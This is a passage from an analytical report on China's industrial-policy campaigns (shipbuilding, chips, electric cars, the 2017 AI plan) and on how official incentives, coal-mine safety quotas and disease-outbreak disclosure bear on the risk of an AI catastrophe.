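| Type of subsidy | Estimated amount, 2006–2013 (billion yuan) | Long-run return if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (such as cheap land for new yards) | 431 | 32% |
| Production (such as cheap steel and export credit) | 156 | 50% |
| Investment (such as cheap long-term loans) | 37 | 74% |
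| All three together | 624 | 18% |

The government spent the most on entry subsidies, which were the least effective kind. They attracted small, high-cost yards, and other subsidies then kept many of these yards in business. In the simulation, 143 firms entered the industry with subsidies and 64 without. New yards were also more likely to stand idle than older ones (74 percent versus 56 percent). By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

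But the government may not have cared much about profit. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the larger fleet lowered freight rates by 6 percent and increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year. They also find some evidence that naval shipbuilding benefited, since the state yards that build warships also build commercial vessels. A government that wanted cheap shipping and a bigger navy might consider the money well spent.

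Europe, Japan and South Korea, like China, had national shipbuilding programmes. *Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, describes the record across countries as mixed.

### Whether the firms would have improved anyway

A company that improves after receiving state money might have improved anyway, so economists need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the money. They usually compare the change in supported companies with the change in similar, unsupported companies over the same years. If productivity rose 5 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second, the estimated effect is one percentage point.

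Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, applied this method to companies on China's stock exchanges. The government never published a list of the plan's beneficiaries, so they searched the annual reports of 3,486 companies for the plan's name and found it in 1,120 companies' reports. These companies appeared to receive more innovation subsidies, but the researchers found little sign that they did more research, won more patents, or became more productive or profitable. However, the version published in 2024 found that the companies did spend more on research relative to sales, though still without a clear gain in patents or productivity, according to SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* (a summary by the Stanford China centre). These companies were already ahead of the others before the plan began,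 so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the plan's effect.

The study is good evidence that the label "Made in China 2025" had done little by 2018 for the companies that used it, but not that Chinese industrial policy as a whole does nothing. The main data stop in 2018, when companies stopped mentioning the plan because the trade war with the United States had made its name embarrassing. That leaves at most four years for research to produce results. The comparison companies also received about as much subsidy in total, so the study mostly compares one kind of state support with another. And if a supported chipmaker sells better parts to both groups, both improve and the measured effect shrinks toward zero.

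*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) covers all direct subsidies to listed companies, which grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The money tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity growth then weakened further. Employment rose, partly because the subsidies' stated purposes included "employment stabilization" and "national unity" as well as research. SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* reports that company size was the strongest predictor of receiving a subsidy. It also reports that the extra jobs later declined, possibly because companies had manipulated their employment numbers to qualify.

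Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. If officials rescue struggling companies, subsidies will correlate with poor productivity even if the subsidies help a little. The bigger problem for judging AI risk is that productivity doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. A laboratory that spent heavily for ten years and then trained a model capable of designing a pathogen would count as a failure by this measure until then, and quite possibly afterward.

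### The bill for the rest of the economy

The fourth measure is how much the rest of the economy loses when the state steers workers, land and loans toward favoured companies and away from others that might have used them better. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. Using a model of how labour and capital are divided among companies, they also estimate that industrial policy lowers the economy's overall productivity by about 1.2 percent. Subsidies led some companies to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers led others to produce too little.

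Some of the waste comes from cities copying other cities' industrial policies. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarises research by Fang, Li and Lu, who found that companies in these imitating cities had lower revenue, profits and productivity.

These are large costs, but a government can bear them for a long time. They are also a poor guide to technical progress, because a model of misallocated labour and capital cannot easily measure the value of benefits such as no longer depending on American chips. Boullenois and colleagues found that over the decade of Made in China 2025, productivity growth stagnated and local governments duplicated one another's projects, but newer Chinese companies took market share from established foreign ones in every targeted sector. In most sectors, the Chinese companies still trailed at the cutting edge. Of the foreign companies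 surveyed, 62 percent expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years.

The US Chamber of Commerce had commissioned the assessment. A year later, it wrote in a preface to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* that results had tracked Beijing's ambitions "to a striking degree". The assessment does not support so strong a verdict. The Chamber represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a reason to emphasise how well China is doing.

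### The chip campaign

The supply of advanced chips limits how fast Chinese developers can train models, so the chip campaign directly affects the AI campaign. Its main instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". According to Fortune (2024), the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, a total of nearly 690 billion yuan.

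TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes how the fund's priorities changed across its three rounds. The first round invested in 75 projects at 23 companies, including SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and YMTC, which makes flash memory for phone storage. The second round put $1.5 billion into SMIC, its largest single investment, and bought a stake in CXMT, another memory maker. The third has moved away from ordinary chip factories toward manufacturing equipment, materials, advanced packaging and AI processors. It put 450 million yuan into a company developing machines to stack the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors.

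Critics of the first round said its scattergun approach invited waste and fraud. In July 2022 China's corruption watchdog began investigating the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several other executives, eeNews Europe reported. Ding and Lu Jun, a former president, were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. The fund also backed chipmakers that went public, such as Shanghai Anlogic, and has begun selling its shares in them, according to Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026).

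The most famous failure, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), was mainly a local government project. It began in November 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) and make some of the most advanced chips in China. Much of what is known about it comes from an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which Boyd translated in *Billion Dollar Heist*. The Dongxihu district government put in 200 million yuan for a tenth of the company. The founders, who had no experience with chips, promised 1.8 billion yuan for the rest. According to 36Kr, they had paid none of it when the company was set up. By January 2019 HSMC had received 6.5 billion yuan, all from the district.

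HSMC then hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and his reputation helped it buy an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. The machine's arrival in December 2019 was marked with a ceremony. A month later HSMC mortgaged it, still unused, for 580 million yuan. The factory was a copy of an old TSMC plant, its floor wasn't level, and workers had to raise the ceiling before the machine would fit. In January 2020, unpaid construction workers stormed the district government's offices. The district later took over HSMC, and in February 2021 the company told its remaining employees to resign.

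The $18.5 billion often cited as HSMC's loss was its planned budget. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reports that 112.3 billion yuan of it never arrived, which leaves less than 16 billion. 36Kr called the company a fraud, but fraud alone doesn't explain why Dongxihu district kept paying. It did so partly because it wanted its own equivalent of YMTC, a working memory-chip maker that a rival district across the city had backed.

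The same city, in the same campaign, produced YMTC, one of China's best chip companies, and HSMC, its most embarrassing one. In October 2020 the national planning agency warned that those who financed failed chip projects would answer for major losses. The State Council's 2025 guidelines on forgiving honest losses are softer, and may make officials more willing to back ambitious projects like YMTC, at the risk of more failures like HSMC.

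China's chipmakers have made real but uneven progress. Chip generations are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. In early 2021 SMIC's best chips were 14-nanometre. By 2023 it was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones, about five years after TSMC began producing that generation. As of 2026 China also has two substantial memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. Earlier, Boullenois and colleagues found that China made too many older kinds of chip but still depended on foreign companies at the cutting edge. They also warn that growing secrecy makes China's technical progress harder to assess. Outsiders struggle to establish how many advanced AI processors its factories can make.

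### Electric cars

Similar methods worked much better with electric cars. Foreign carmakers had spent a century improving petrol engines but had no such lead in batteries. The state restricted foreign competition and helped create demand, and Chinese companies became strong competitors worldwide. An earlier policy had made foreign carmakers work through joint ventures with Chinese partners, and Branstetter and colleagues cite research finding that it backfired.

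The success came with overcapacity. Boullenois and colleagues list cars and batteries among the industries where China can make far more than its own consumers buy, which increases exports and angers trading partners. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that industrial policy usually creates many more losers than winners, and questions whether even electric cars should count as a success.

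Cato may be right that Chinese taxpayers got poor value. Economists count both unsold electric cars and the money spent on HSMC, which never produced a chip, as waste. But the cars work, and only that kind of waste leaves the country with a new capability. Whether waste in Chinese AI suggests that the campaign is failing therefore depends on which kind it is.

Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies advanced most where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or was too new to have an established global leader. AI meets the first two conditions, but American companies already lead it even though it is new. The pattern would suggest fairly good odds for the AI campaign if China did not still trail in chips, which also need a lot of capital and have a huge home market.

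### Scoring the 2017 AI plan

The 2017 plan set interim targets for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan in size by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 2020: level with the leading countries | Close in facial recognition, missed in language models |
| 2025: major breakthroughs | Arguably met by DeepSeek's R1 |
| 2025: core industry above 400 billion yuan | Met early by the official count, which was 578 billion yuan for 2023 |
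| 2030: the world's main centre of AI innovation | Undecided, with three American companies still ahead in 2026 by Remler's ranking |

The industry-size target is the least informative of these, because the industry's measured size depends on which companies are counted, and almost none of them could build a frontier model. The 2020 target is more informative. China did best in facial recognition, where police agencies bought the product and supplied the data. In language models, it was far enough behind that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush to catch up.

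The 2025 result might have happened without the 2017 plan. R1 was a major advance by almost anyone's standard, but DeepSeek built it with a hedge fund's money. The campaign deserves some indirect credit, since the state pays for universities and research, but it's hard to argue that R1 or Alibaba's Qwen models would not exist without the plan. Without it, China might have somewhat fewer AI companies but much the same leading ones. Zhipu is the main exception among the language-model developers, and DeepSeek's computing supply may become another if the state's chip investments succeed.

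The AI campaign resembles shipbuilding most in data centres, where many local governments are building at once and much of the capacity is idle. If most of a data centre's costs are fixed, each hour of useful computing costs about four times as much at 25 percent of capacity as at full use. Planners who measure success by the number of processors installed would miss this higher cost.

Idle processors, unlike idle shipyards, could add to catastrophic risk. They are of limited use for training a frontier model, because training normally takes thousands of similar chips working closely together and many of these centres are small and scattered. Running a finished model is much easier to spread across separate sites. If Beijing succeeds in pooling the country's processors in one network, as it intends to under its five-year plan, processors that look wasted today could run large numbers of AI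 agents.

### Which kind of success is dangerous

A campaign can raise the risk of catastrophe by making a dangerous capability arrive sooner, even if it makes no one careless. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that once a country has the capability, there is a 3 percent chance each year that a catastrophe starts there. The capability arrives in three years without a campaign and in one year with a successful one.

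| Case | Chance of a catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| No campaign, or a campaign that fails | 6% |
| Successful campaign, safety unchanged | 11% |
| Successful campaign that doubles the yearly risk | 22% |

If the campaign has only a one-in-three chance of success and leaves safety unchanged, the five-year risk is about 8 percent. A campaign that only wastes money adds no risk through this route.

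The second row applies to anyone who speeds up AI, including American companies that spend far more on it than the Chinese state does. To show that the way China runs campaigns makes it a likelier starting point for a catastrophe, the evidence has to fit the third row, where the technology works and the safeguards get worse. The argument by Drexel and his co-authors therefore holds only if the Chinese state is good at building things and bad at making them safe. If anything, HSMC and the idle data centres count against that argument.

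The economic record of Chinese campaigns offers little reassurance about AI risk, because the measures on which they do worst, productivity and economy-wide cost, are the least relevant to danger. A campaign with an 18 percent return made China the world's largest shipbuilder, and an AI campaign with the same return could still produce a dangerous model.

The shipbuilding study also bears on whether a campaign increases danger worldwide or mainly moves it. Most of China's extra ships replaced ships that someone else would have built. AI probably works differently, because a capable Chinese model doesn't stop an American company from building its own, and the company may well hurry in response.

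The economic evaluations above cannot show how often technical success comes with a safety failure, because Barwick, Branstetter, Boullenois, Garcia-Macia and their colleagues measured output, profits, patents, market share and productivity, but not accidents. Their evidence can only set an upper limit, since the combination cannot be more common than technical success. By the European Chamber's strict standard, three of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025 achieved clear leadership, so at most three could have combined leadership with poor safety. A looser standard of success, such as meeting most targets, would raise that limit considerably. The looser standard is also more relevant to AI, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

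Of those three sectors, high-speed rail has the best-known disaster, the Wenzhou collision of 2011. Boullenois and colleagues consider that China had essentially reached its goals in high-speed rail by 2015, so the campaign succeeded but killed people along the way. One crash doesn't show that the railway is unsafe for the distance people travel on it, or less safe than railways elsewhere. The Great Leap Forward, the deadliest campaign on Drexel and Kelley's list, is different because it also failed technically, and that failure caused the deaths. It is a warning about what happens when a government forces the use of a technology that doesn't work, such as a mediocre AI system in charge of a power grid, and is much less relevant to a laboratory that succeeds.

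## How officials trade speed against accidents

State risk appetite is how much possible harm a government accepts in exchange for faster technological or economic gain. It can't be observed directly, so people infer China's from what its leaders and boosters say, what its officials are rewarded for, or what its public will tolerate. These sources can support different conclusions. China's 1993 law on mine safety listed protecting miners and developing the mining industry as purposes in the same sentence, and its text did not show which would take priority in practice. Over the next decade, thousands of people a year continued to die in the mines.

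### What the boast was about

The idea that Beijing tolerates more risk seems to owe a lot to Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist in Beijing. Drexel and Kelley quote his remark about risk-sensitive American politicians. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee calls the Chinese government's approach "techno-utilitarian". According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he writes that this approach "rewards proactive investment and adoption", whereas American politics punishes missteps and waste in funding new technology.

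The risk in that passage is mostly that of wasting public money, which the 2025 rules forgiving fund managers' losses also address. Lee comes closer to discussing physical harm when he writes about self-driving cars. He expects Chinese leaders to allow the cars once they think the cars will save lives overall, and to sort out the hard cases later, while Americans argue about the ethics first. Such leaders would accept some deaths, but only if the technology prevented more. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a small chance of an enormous loss. Lee also invests in Chinese AI companies, which gave him a reason to make their government sound bold.

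### What the public accepts

Ipsos surveyed about 19,500 adults online in 28 countries in 2022. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see more good than harm in AI, and were more than twice as likely as Americans to do so. The survey is better evidence than Lee's remark, but for a different claim. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population, which could inflate the Chinese figure.

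Later surveys found the same gap. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The public relations firm Edelman reported in 2025 that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Online samples don't explain the whole gap, because the 2019 World Risk Poll, which used telephone and face-to-face interviews, found that 9 percent of people in China expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next twenty years. In North America, 47 percent did.

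People in China are optimistic about AI. Drexel told Joe Webster that he had heard America described as in its "Black Mirror phase" and China as still in its "Star Trek phase". Kelley thought that hard lessons had moved Americans out of the "Star Trek phase", and that "disaster amnesia" would keep China in it.

Genetically modified food does not fit that theory well. In a 2016 survey of Chinese consumers, Cui and Shoemaker found that 47 percent had a negative view of it and only 12 percent a positive one. The government had spent heavily on modified crops and certified two strains of modified rice as safe in 2009, but it never let farmers grow them commercially, partly because so many people objected. So the Chinese public can turn against a technology, and officials sometimes give way. It is harder to guess whether they would give way on AI. Someone who enjoys a translation app may still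 want the state to check whether a model can help make a pathogen, but none of these surveys asked about that.

### What officials are rewarded for

Party officials one level up, rather than voters, decide whether a Chinese mayor is promoted, and for much of the past forty years they have paid close attention to economic growth. Economists call the resulting competition a promotion tournament, in which local officials' measured results, above all growth, affect who moves up.

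Researchers disagree about how strong the tournament is. Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found that in the party's Central Committee, ties to powerful patrons mattered a lot and growth mattered little. The two findings may be compatible, since Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) found that performance matters most for county officials and less at higher levels.

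*Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that a city's record of deaths in coal-mine disasters tended to resemble those of other cities in the same province, whose officials compete for the same promotions, but not those of nearby cities across a provincial border. If this is because officials watch their rivals, an official wants to avoid being the worst in the province and gains little from being much safer than everyone else.

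The danger comes from officials hiding bad news. When superiors set a target and careers depend on meeting it, officials have reason to hurry and to keep quiet if hurrying goes wrong. Their superiors then see only the good figures and leave the target alone or raise it. By the time the harm is too large to hide, it is usually hard to reverse.

The Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1960 is the worst case on record. Mao's government demanded impossible harvests, officials falsely reported that they had achieved them, and the state based its share of the grain on those reports. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died.

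Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested whether career incentives made this worse. Provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Central Committee stood to gain much status and privilege from promotion to full membership, one step up. Full members had less to gain from zeal because the next step, the Politburo, was out of reach for nearly all of them. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternate members handed over about 3 percent more grain than they should have, and that an extra 1.1 people per thousand died there. Rank explained only about a sixth of the famine's excess death rate. The estimate is fragile because there were so few provinces and the party chose which leaders held which rank.

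*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) identifies one of those causes. During the famine, death rates were higher in areas that grew more food per person, the reverse of the normal pattern. The state set its grain demands in advance, based on expected harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. To see why this was so deadly, suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year.

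| Kilograms per person (invented) | Productive area | Poor area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Amount the state takes | 200 | 50 |
| Left to eat, if the forecast is right | 200 | 200 |
| Left to eat, if harvests fall 15% short | 140 | 162.5 |

In this example, people starve if the state cannot learn about the bad harvest and change its demands in time. A government can fail at this last step, correction, even if its officials are not ambitious and nobody lies at the earlier steps.

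### Local collusion in the coal mines

Data on coal mining are much better and more recent than data on the Great Leap. In the early 2000s, China's mines were the deadliest in the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* gives an official rate of 2.73 deaths per million tonnes of coal in 2005, compared with 0.04 in the United States.

Beijing had passed plenty of safety rules. China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* blames the "tangled web of collusion" between mine owners and the local officials who were supposed to enforce them. After 81 miners drowned in Nandan county in 2001, local officials helped the owner cover it up, and it later emerged that a county leader had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes. In Henan in 2010, gas in a mine stayed above the limit for 22 hours and managers ignored the warning before an explosion killed 32 miners.

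Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used two policy changes to test whether collusion between provinces and mines increased deaths. In March 1998 the central government, whose largest mines were losing money, handed the management and safety supervision of 94 of them to the provinces. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision. If collusion causes deaths, they should have risen in those three years and fallen afterwards.

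Across 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005, provincial control raised the death rate in coal mines by roughly half of its average of about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes. Higher production does not explain the increase, since death rates tended to be lower where output was higher.

The more convincing result concerns the vice-governor in charge of industrial safety in each province. About 43 percent of the 71 people who held the job were born in the province where they served. Jia and Nie reasoned that natives could make corrupt deals more easily, because bribery requires trust, which comes from long acquaintance. During the three years of provincial control, the death rate was about 4 per million tonnes higher where the vice-governor was a native, in a period when the average was 3.3. Before 1998 and after 2001, when Beijing was in charge of safety, the vice-governor's birthplace made no detectable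 difference.

Natives might also have hidden deaths better than outsiders, but that would make the true difference larger than the measured one. Still, the test relies on a single policy change that lasted three years. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), the version published in an economics journal, says more cautiously that decentralisation "is correlated with" higher death rates.

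Jia and Nie also found fewer deaths in provinces that published more newspapers per person, which fits the idea that publicity makes collusion riskier. They call this finding very preliminary, and the link is weaker when they compare years under the same vice-governor.

### Companies with a former official in charge

Most Chinese AI developers are private companies, so a study of listed companies is more relevant to them. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers 276 companies in mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction, where 1,332 workers died from 2008 to 2013. It counts a company as connected if one of its top executives had been vice-mayor of its home city or held a post of similar or higher rank. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others.

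Connected companies are larger and differ in other ways, so Fisman and Wang also followed individual companies as former officials joined or left them. After these adjustments, the death rate was still two to three times as high when a company had a connected executive. Fisman and Wang had put it at five times in a 2013 draft, so the size of the effect depends on the sample and the method, though connected companies had the higher death rate in both versions.

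The connections seem to have kept inspectors away. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that in years without a death, 4.6 percent of unconnected companies had a publicly reported major safety audit, while no connected company did. After a death, audit rates were identical, and connected companies' shares fell by as much as 9 percent relative to those of other companies. The executives often left, although 19 of the 26 whom Fisman and Wang traced found senior jobs elsewhere.

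Fisman and Wang set out a simple model of when such an executive is worth hiring. Let *s* be the safety spending a company avoids, *R* − *C* its profit before safety costs, *α* the executive's share of that profit, *p* the chance of a fatal accident and *F* the fine. The company gains by hiring if

*s* ≥ *α*(*R* − *C*) + *pF*.

The last term was tiny in practice. The law capped the fine on a company at 300,000 yuan, so with a 10 percent chance of a fatal accident the expected fine was at most 30,000 yuan. By comparison, a chemical company with revenue of 1 billion yuan had to set aside about 7 million yuan for safety. Regulators could also suspend a licence or close a mine, which would hurt a company far more than a fine, but it could reasonably discount that threat if inspectors never came. A fine for skipping safety tests would likewise change an AI developer's behaviour only if the fine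 were large or detection were very likely.

The study also offers some evidence that better incentives for officials save lives. In 2005, provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials whose areas missed their safety targets. By 2014, 20 of China's 31 provinces had them. After provinces adopted the rules, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and 30 percent at others. Provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, and coal-producing provinces were the most likely to do so, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

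After a province adopted the rules, its connected companies received fewer fines for pollution. Fisman and Wang suspect that officials who could no longer do these companies favours on safety did them favours on pollution instead. A strict target for one kind of AI harm could likewise lead officials to neglect other harms that nobody counts.

### The safety quotas

The targets behind those rules are a rare case in which the Chinese government put a number on the deaths it would accept. Since 2004 it has given each province a safety quota, a ceiling on accidental deaths, which the province divides among its cities. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview, Fisman gives the example of a governor allowed 1,300 deaths, whose career is safe at that number but probably stuck if there is one more.

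Recorded deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, roughly as much as the quotas required. Fisman and Wang found the close match suspicious and investigated it in a second study, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

Dividing reported deaths by the ceiling for each province, year and type of accident gives a ratio that is above 1 when the province exceeded its ceiling and missed its target. The ratios bunched at 1 and slightly below it, and very few were slightly above. If officials had simply made work safer, the ratios should have spread out smoothly, with about as many just above 1 as just below. The figures up to the end of September showed no break at 1, so the adjustment happened in the last three months of the year.

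Chance cannot produce this pattern. If a province can expect 1,300 deaths and they happen independently, the actual total will typically be about 36 above or below that. Honest effort could produce some of the pattern, because a governor who sees the count approaching the ceiling can save lives by shutting the mines in December. But it could not explain all of it, because governors cannot shut the roads, and the pattern appears in every category of accidental death that the study covers.

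Fisman thinks that officials reclassified borderline deaths, but he does not claim that they hid bodies. Some Chicago police did something similar when, under pressure to reduce homicides, they relabelled killings as deaths from natural causes. Definitions leave room for this. Chinese police, for instance, counted a road death only if the victim died within seven days of the crash.

The bunching alone doesn't show that false reporting accounts for much of the 45 percent fall. A province that had 1,340 deaths and reported 1,300 understated its total by only 3 percent. Provinces that tied promotions to the quotas reported larger falls than the others, which Fisman and Wang take as a sign that the incentive produced both real improvement and manipulation.

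However, the test can only catch officials who hide just enough deaths to meet the ceiling. A province that hid a third of its deaths every year would pass, because its ceiling would also be based on false numbers. Road deaths suggest that undercounting happens on a large scale, whether or not it is deliberate. For 2016, Chinese police reported about 58,000 road deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated about 256,000.

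### How much of the fall in coal deaths is real

China's official count of coal-mine deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 225 in 2020, while production more than doubled. The 97 percent drop deserves some suspicion, because the country has a record of falsifying these figures.

Most of the reported fall in mine deaths is probably real. Suppose officials counted every death in 2002 but hid three out of four in 2020. The true number for 2020 would then be 900, still a fall of 87 percent. The early figures were probably less accurate than the later ones. Experts cited by the Jamestown Foundation said that mine owners routinely falsified the death count in those years. When the government introduced stricter reporting rules in 2008, the share of companies reporting at least one death in the industries Fisman and Wang studied jumped eightfold in one year. If reporting improved over time, the real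 fall was steeper than the official one.

Large accidents are also hard to hide. Fisman and Wang compared company reports, government records and the press, and found that the official sources included every accident with three or more deaths that the newspapers reported. They checked only listed companies, and a remote private mine could hide more.

The causes of the fall in coal mine deaths are fairly well understood. The government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines, and large mines replaced miners with machines. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign seems to have helped as well. *Anti-corruption, safety compliance and coal mine deaths* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that between 2004 and 2017 death rates fell more in provinces where the campaign was more intense. Mines there committed fewer safety violations and invested more, and their profits fell. This is what one would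 expect if the mines had been bribing officials to avoid safety costs and then had to start paying those costs.

The United States took longer to make a similar improvement. Its coal mining deaths peaked at 3,242 in 1907, and the annual toll did not stay below 200 until the early 1970s. China had the advantage of copying existing equipment and methods. Even so, whether its coal mines are evidence of a reckless state depends on the decade. Their record in 2002 supports Drexel and Kelley's argument, but by 2020 the same state, after tolerating the deaths for a long time, had cut them faster than the United States did.

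### Hiding bad news from Beijing and from everyone else

Local officials hide bad news from Beijing, which delays the response. Beijing also hides it from the public and from other countries. That may not delay the response if the people who can fix the problem know about it, but it keeps outsiders from protecting themselves or learning from the problem.

Chinese officials were slow to disclose the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, then mounted a huge public health campaign against it. The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals were treating far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the central government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the capital's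 official count rose from 37 cases to more than 300 in a day. By the end of June the World Health Organization had lifted its warning against travel to Beijing. SARS killed 774 people worldwide.

China then built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national authorities, but it did not prevent a repeat. In the last days of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan warned one another about a new pneumonia. The police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours. For much of the first half of January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings, Wuhan announced no new cases. The national government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people and closed off Wuhan three days later. The mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation from above to disclose information, which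 suggests that local officials were not solely to blame.

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) modelled the Covid-19 epidemic in China. They estimated that imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented 66 percent of the country's cases up to the end of February, and that imposing them three weeks earlier would have prevented 95 percent.

On 21 March 2022, China Eastern flight MU5735, a Boeing 737, fell almost vertically into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people aboard. International rules ask the investigating country to publish a final report within a year if it can. In short statements on the first two anniversaries, the Chinese aviation regulator identified no fault in the aircraft and gave no cause. More than three years after the crash, it had still not published its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that American officials who had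 seen the flight data thought someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the plane into a dive.

Nobody could have hidden the crash, and the regulator had the flight recorders within days. It could act on what it learned, for instance by changing how airlines screen pilots, without telling the public. Withholding the findings probably did less to endanger Chinese passengers than to keep everyone else from learning from the crash. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model had tried to escape its controls, and the government withheld that finding too, the laboratory might fix the problem while developers in other countries encountered it unprepared.

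American companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures, but people who speak up are worse off in China. Kelley told Joe Webster that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely manage to raise public awareness, so they face a severe backlash for little effect. An American engineer who leaks a safety report may lose a job and face a lawsuit, but newspapers can print the report. China's rules on reporting AI incidents may help the regulator learn of more of them, though officials were also required to report bad news about SARS and coal mines.

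### When Beijing changes course

The record partly supports the objection that China's leaders can move very fast once harm threatens political stability. They don't need to win a vote or survive a court challenge, and they can dismiss a minister or close an industry overnight.

| Case | Harm began | Beijing changed course | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine | Winter of 1958–59 | Late 1960 | About two years |
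| Provincial control of coal-mine safety | March 1998 | February 2001 | About three years |
| SARS | November 2002 | April 2003 | About five months |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | January 2020 | About seven weeks |

The response to COVID-19 was the fastest of the four but was still weeks too slow. A three-year response was tolerable for coal mining because each accident killed a limited number of people and the next one gave Beijing another chance to learn. Central correction works when people can see the harm, can tell what caused it, and have time to act before it becomes irreversible. Coal-mine deaths met all three conditions, and SARS met them narrowly, because patients were usually most infectious after they were ill enough to be in hospital.

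Leaders must also be willing to hear that they were wrong. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao purged him, and officials pursued the policy even harder for another year, through the deadliest part of the famine. The zero-COVID policy, which Xi had personally championed, was a milder case. The government kept it through most of 2022, after the virus had become too infectious to contain, and then dropped it in December with little preparation. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for the following five weeks, while Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months.

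Some AI harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots or fraud committed with them, resemble coal mine accidents because victims will complain, the cause will be clear, and regulators will have time to respond. The Chinese government may well handle these harms at least as firmly as the American government. It also has only a handful of leading developers to watch, whereas mine inspectors had tens of thousands of mines. But a local government can have a great deal invested in one of those developers. If DeepSeek had a serious accident, officials in Zhejiang would probably be among the first to know, and they would have the most to lose from telling Beijing.

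The catastrophic cases fail one or more of the conditions. A gang abroad that uses a modified Chinese model to attack a power grid may leave no proof of which model it used, and the damage would not threaten stability in China. An engineered pathogen could spread for weeks before anyone identified it. A program that copies itself across the internet could do most of its damage within hours, as NotPetya did, and a government that needs seven weeks, or even seven days, to react would act too late. The American government would also be too slow, which is an argument for preventing such failures during development. But in China, the officials closest to the developers currently have adoption targets to meet under AI Plus and no quota for AI accidents.

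## Safety records in five other industries

One reason CNAS gives for expecting AI catastrophes to start in China is the government's "track record of authoritarian crisis mismanagement". Drexel and Withers draw part of that record from other high-technology industries, especially space and biotechnology. The accidents they have in mind were real, but a list of accidents is weak evidence of how dangerous an industry is unless one also knows how much the industry did without an accident and how other countries fared at the same work.

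China has about two-thirds of the world's high-speed railway and launches more rockets than any country except the United States, so it would have a long list of accidents even if it were as careful as any other country. An equally long American list would include two space shuttles, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator was the first to ground that plane, two days before the American regulator did. Lists of Chinese accidents also tend to leave out industries where little went wrong, such as commercial aviation. Chinese airlines had no fatal crashes between August 2010 and March 2022.

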